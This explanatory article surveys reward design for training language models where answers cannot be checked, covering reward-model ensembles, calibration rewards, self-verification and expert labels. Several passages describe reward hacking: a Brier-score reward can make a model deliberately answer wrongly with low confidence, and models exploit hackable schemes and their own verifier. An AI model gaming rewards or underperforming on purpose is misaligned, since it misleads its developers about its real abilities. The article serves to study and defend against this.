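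Adding more reward models doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models n grows, training approaches the best policy for their average reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That is the policy people want if the average is unbiased, but if the models share a bias, training converges to the policy that best fits the bias. Models from different developers should share fewer errors, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even evaluators with different pretraining have some failures in common.

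### Rewards for honest confidence

Other researchers reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

A badly designed scheme can reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose the reward is just the negative Brier score, which is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's reported confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24 on average if it tries its best and reports 60%. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and reports a confidence near zero, it gets a reward close to the maximum of 0.

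Adding 1 to the reward for each right answer removes the incentive to make deliberate mistakes. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward becomes p², where p is its chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right now averages 0.36 for its best attempt and about 0 for a deliberate mistake. If the Brier penalty counts double, however, a model with a 40% chance of being right averages −0.08 for its best attempt, so a deliberate mistake scores higher again.

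Tan, Lin and colleagues call a scheme non-hackable if it rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. They prove that, in the weaker version of this definition, a scheme qualifies exactly when it meets two conditions. There must be a function h(c), never positive, for which the slopes of the rewards are:

f′(c) = (c − 1) × h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c)

As confidence approaches zero, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. For the Brier score with the added 1, h(c) is −2 at every confidence level. In the experiments, models exploited the hackable schemes on some questions, while the non-hackable schemes were harder to exploit.

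All of these schemes need labels to determine whether the reward is f or g. If we replace the answer key with a majority vote, the model learns to predict whether its answer will win the vote. Once the model has fully sharpened onto a wrong answer, that answer always wins, so the reward would favour 100% confidence in it.

### Evidence from outside the model

The most direct remedy is a check that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs, such as running a program's tests or having a proof checker verify each step of a formal proof. He et al. also describe a method for integration problems, which are hard to solve but easy to check by evaluating the proposed answer at sampled points. Such checks remain just as reliable as the model improves, but they can be incomplete. A program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement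 matches the original question.

Unlabelled text can provide evidence in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. One variant of next-word prediction rewards the model for how much its reasoning helps the prediction. Another collects questions and answers from the web, including legal ones, and turns them into multiple-choice questions. People wrote this text, so it can correct the model's errors but can also repeat errors that are common in society. If most documents about anxious young patients describe panic attacks, the model may still learn to treat youth and anxiety as signs of a panic attack.

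### Can a model check its own work?

Checking is often easier than solving, so a model might be a useful judge of its own answers. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 93, one solution is 4 × 25 − 7. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After each attempt, they gave the model its own expression to check and asked it to answer true or false.

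Details in the paper indicate that this reward was intrinsic by the definition used here, although the paper classes it as external. The model's own verdict seems to have set the reward, while a ground-truth scoring program only measured the results. One sentence suggests that the program computed the reward, but the paper calls the verdict the proxy reward used during training. It also reports that reward accuracy fell near step 200 as the model tried to exploit the verifier. Accuracy would have stayed at 100% if the program had set the reward.

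After the dip, reward accuracy recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. An accuracy of 0.5 is modest, since a judge that accepts every answer would reach it when half the answers are right. Even so, both models did better with this reward than with one based on average log-probability. An instruction-following version of the smaller model started above 60% and passed 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them.

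The result may not extend far beyond puzzles. The model needs only simple arithmetic to check an expression, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the same knowledge as making one. In the DAPO experiments by Tan and colleagues, rewards from a language-model judge lowered average accuracy from 25.7% to 13.4%, the worst result of any method they compared.

### A few expert labels

Developers can also combine a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. *DE-Venus* uses verified rewards for labelled questions and pseudo-labels for the rest. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses the labelled examples to train a small classifier that predicts whether a chain of reasoning and its answer are correct. The classifier then selects training examples from the unlabelled questions.

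Both approaches add evidence that can contradict a confident majority, but the benefit depends on which questions the experts label. If they label only questions where the model's attempts disagree, they will miss its most consistent mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by disagreement among reward models was no better than choosing at random. Labeling a random sample, with extra cases from unusual groups, is safer.

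### Checks before deployment

Before anyone relies on a model, its developer can check whether training has reinforced shortcuts. In their survey, Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the reliability of the feedback separately from the model's abilities, because a model's scores can rise while its rewards become less reliable.

The developer can first check the reward itself by regularly measuring reward accuracy and the share of correct pseudo-labels on a labelled sample of training questions. Both measures are necessary because reward accuracy can stay high even when many pseudo-labels are wrong. The developer should also calculate them for each group of cases, since a good average can hide poor results for a group like the atypical patients in the diagnostic example.

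Measuring accuracy on atypical cases requires a separate test set. A random sample of 200 patients would include only about 20 atypical ones. Even if the model diagnosed all 20 correctly, its true error rate in that group could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 300 atypical patients and no errors, the limit is about 1%.

Testers can learn what the model relies on by altering cues. An irrelevant change, such as a new reference number, shouldn't affect the answer, while a decisive one should. If the warehouse worker's wage rises above the legal threshold, the advice about her contract should change. Testers should also compare the model's actions, because a shortcut can change those without lowering accuracy, as happened with the pointless web searches.

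Finally, experts can review the reasoning behind both right and wrong answers. They should see the question as well as the response. They should also judge responses from before and after training without knowing which is which, because otherwise they can't tell whether training caused the faults they find. The developer should keep all these cases out of training and use a separate set to decide when to stop training.

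### Where no checker exists

The remedies differ in what they require and in what happens to a mistake that wins most of the votes.

| Remedy | Outside evidence needed | Training as a whole | A mistake that wins most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | Short delay before collapse | Still reinforced |
| Early stopping | Small labelled set | Avoids collapse if timed well | Reinforced until training stops |
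| Few problems | None | Stable in tests | Can become permanent |
| Co-rewarding | None | Stable in tests | Reinforced unless the second view disagrees |
| RESTRAIN | None | Higher scores than majority vote | Reinforced, but less if the vote is split |
| RLER | None | Stable in tests | Reinforced unless the other model outvotes it |
| Entropy bonus | Rough balance of answers | Instability moved elsewhere | Still reinforced |
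| Calibration reward | Answer key | Depends on the scheme | Penalised |
| Program tests or proof checker | A reliable check | Avoids rewarding errors the check can detect | Penalised if the check detects it |
| Some expert labels | Labelled sample | Depends on the sample | Penalised on labelled questions |

Most remedies that need no outside evidence can be used for medical and legal questions, but those that rely on votes are hard to apply to free text such as a letter of legal advice. Of these remedies, a vote across models from different developers is the most likely to expose a shared mistake, although it costs more and all the models will still share some misconceptions.

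When no program can check the answers, expert labels on a random sample are the most practical source of independent evidence. If specialists can label only a few hundred cases, those cases may be more useful for testing than for training, because without labeled test cases nobody can tell whether the other remedies worked.
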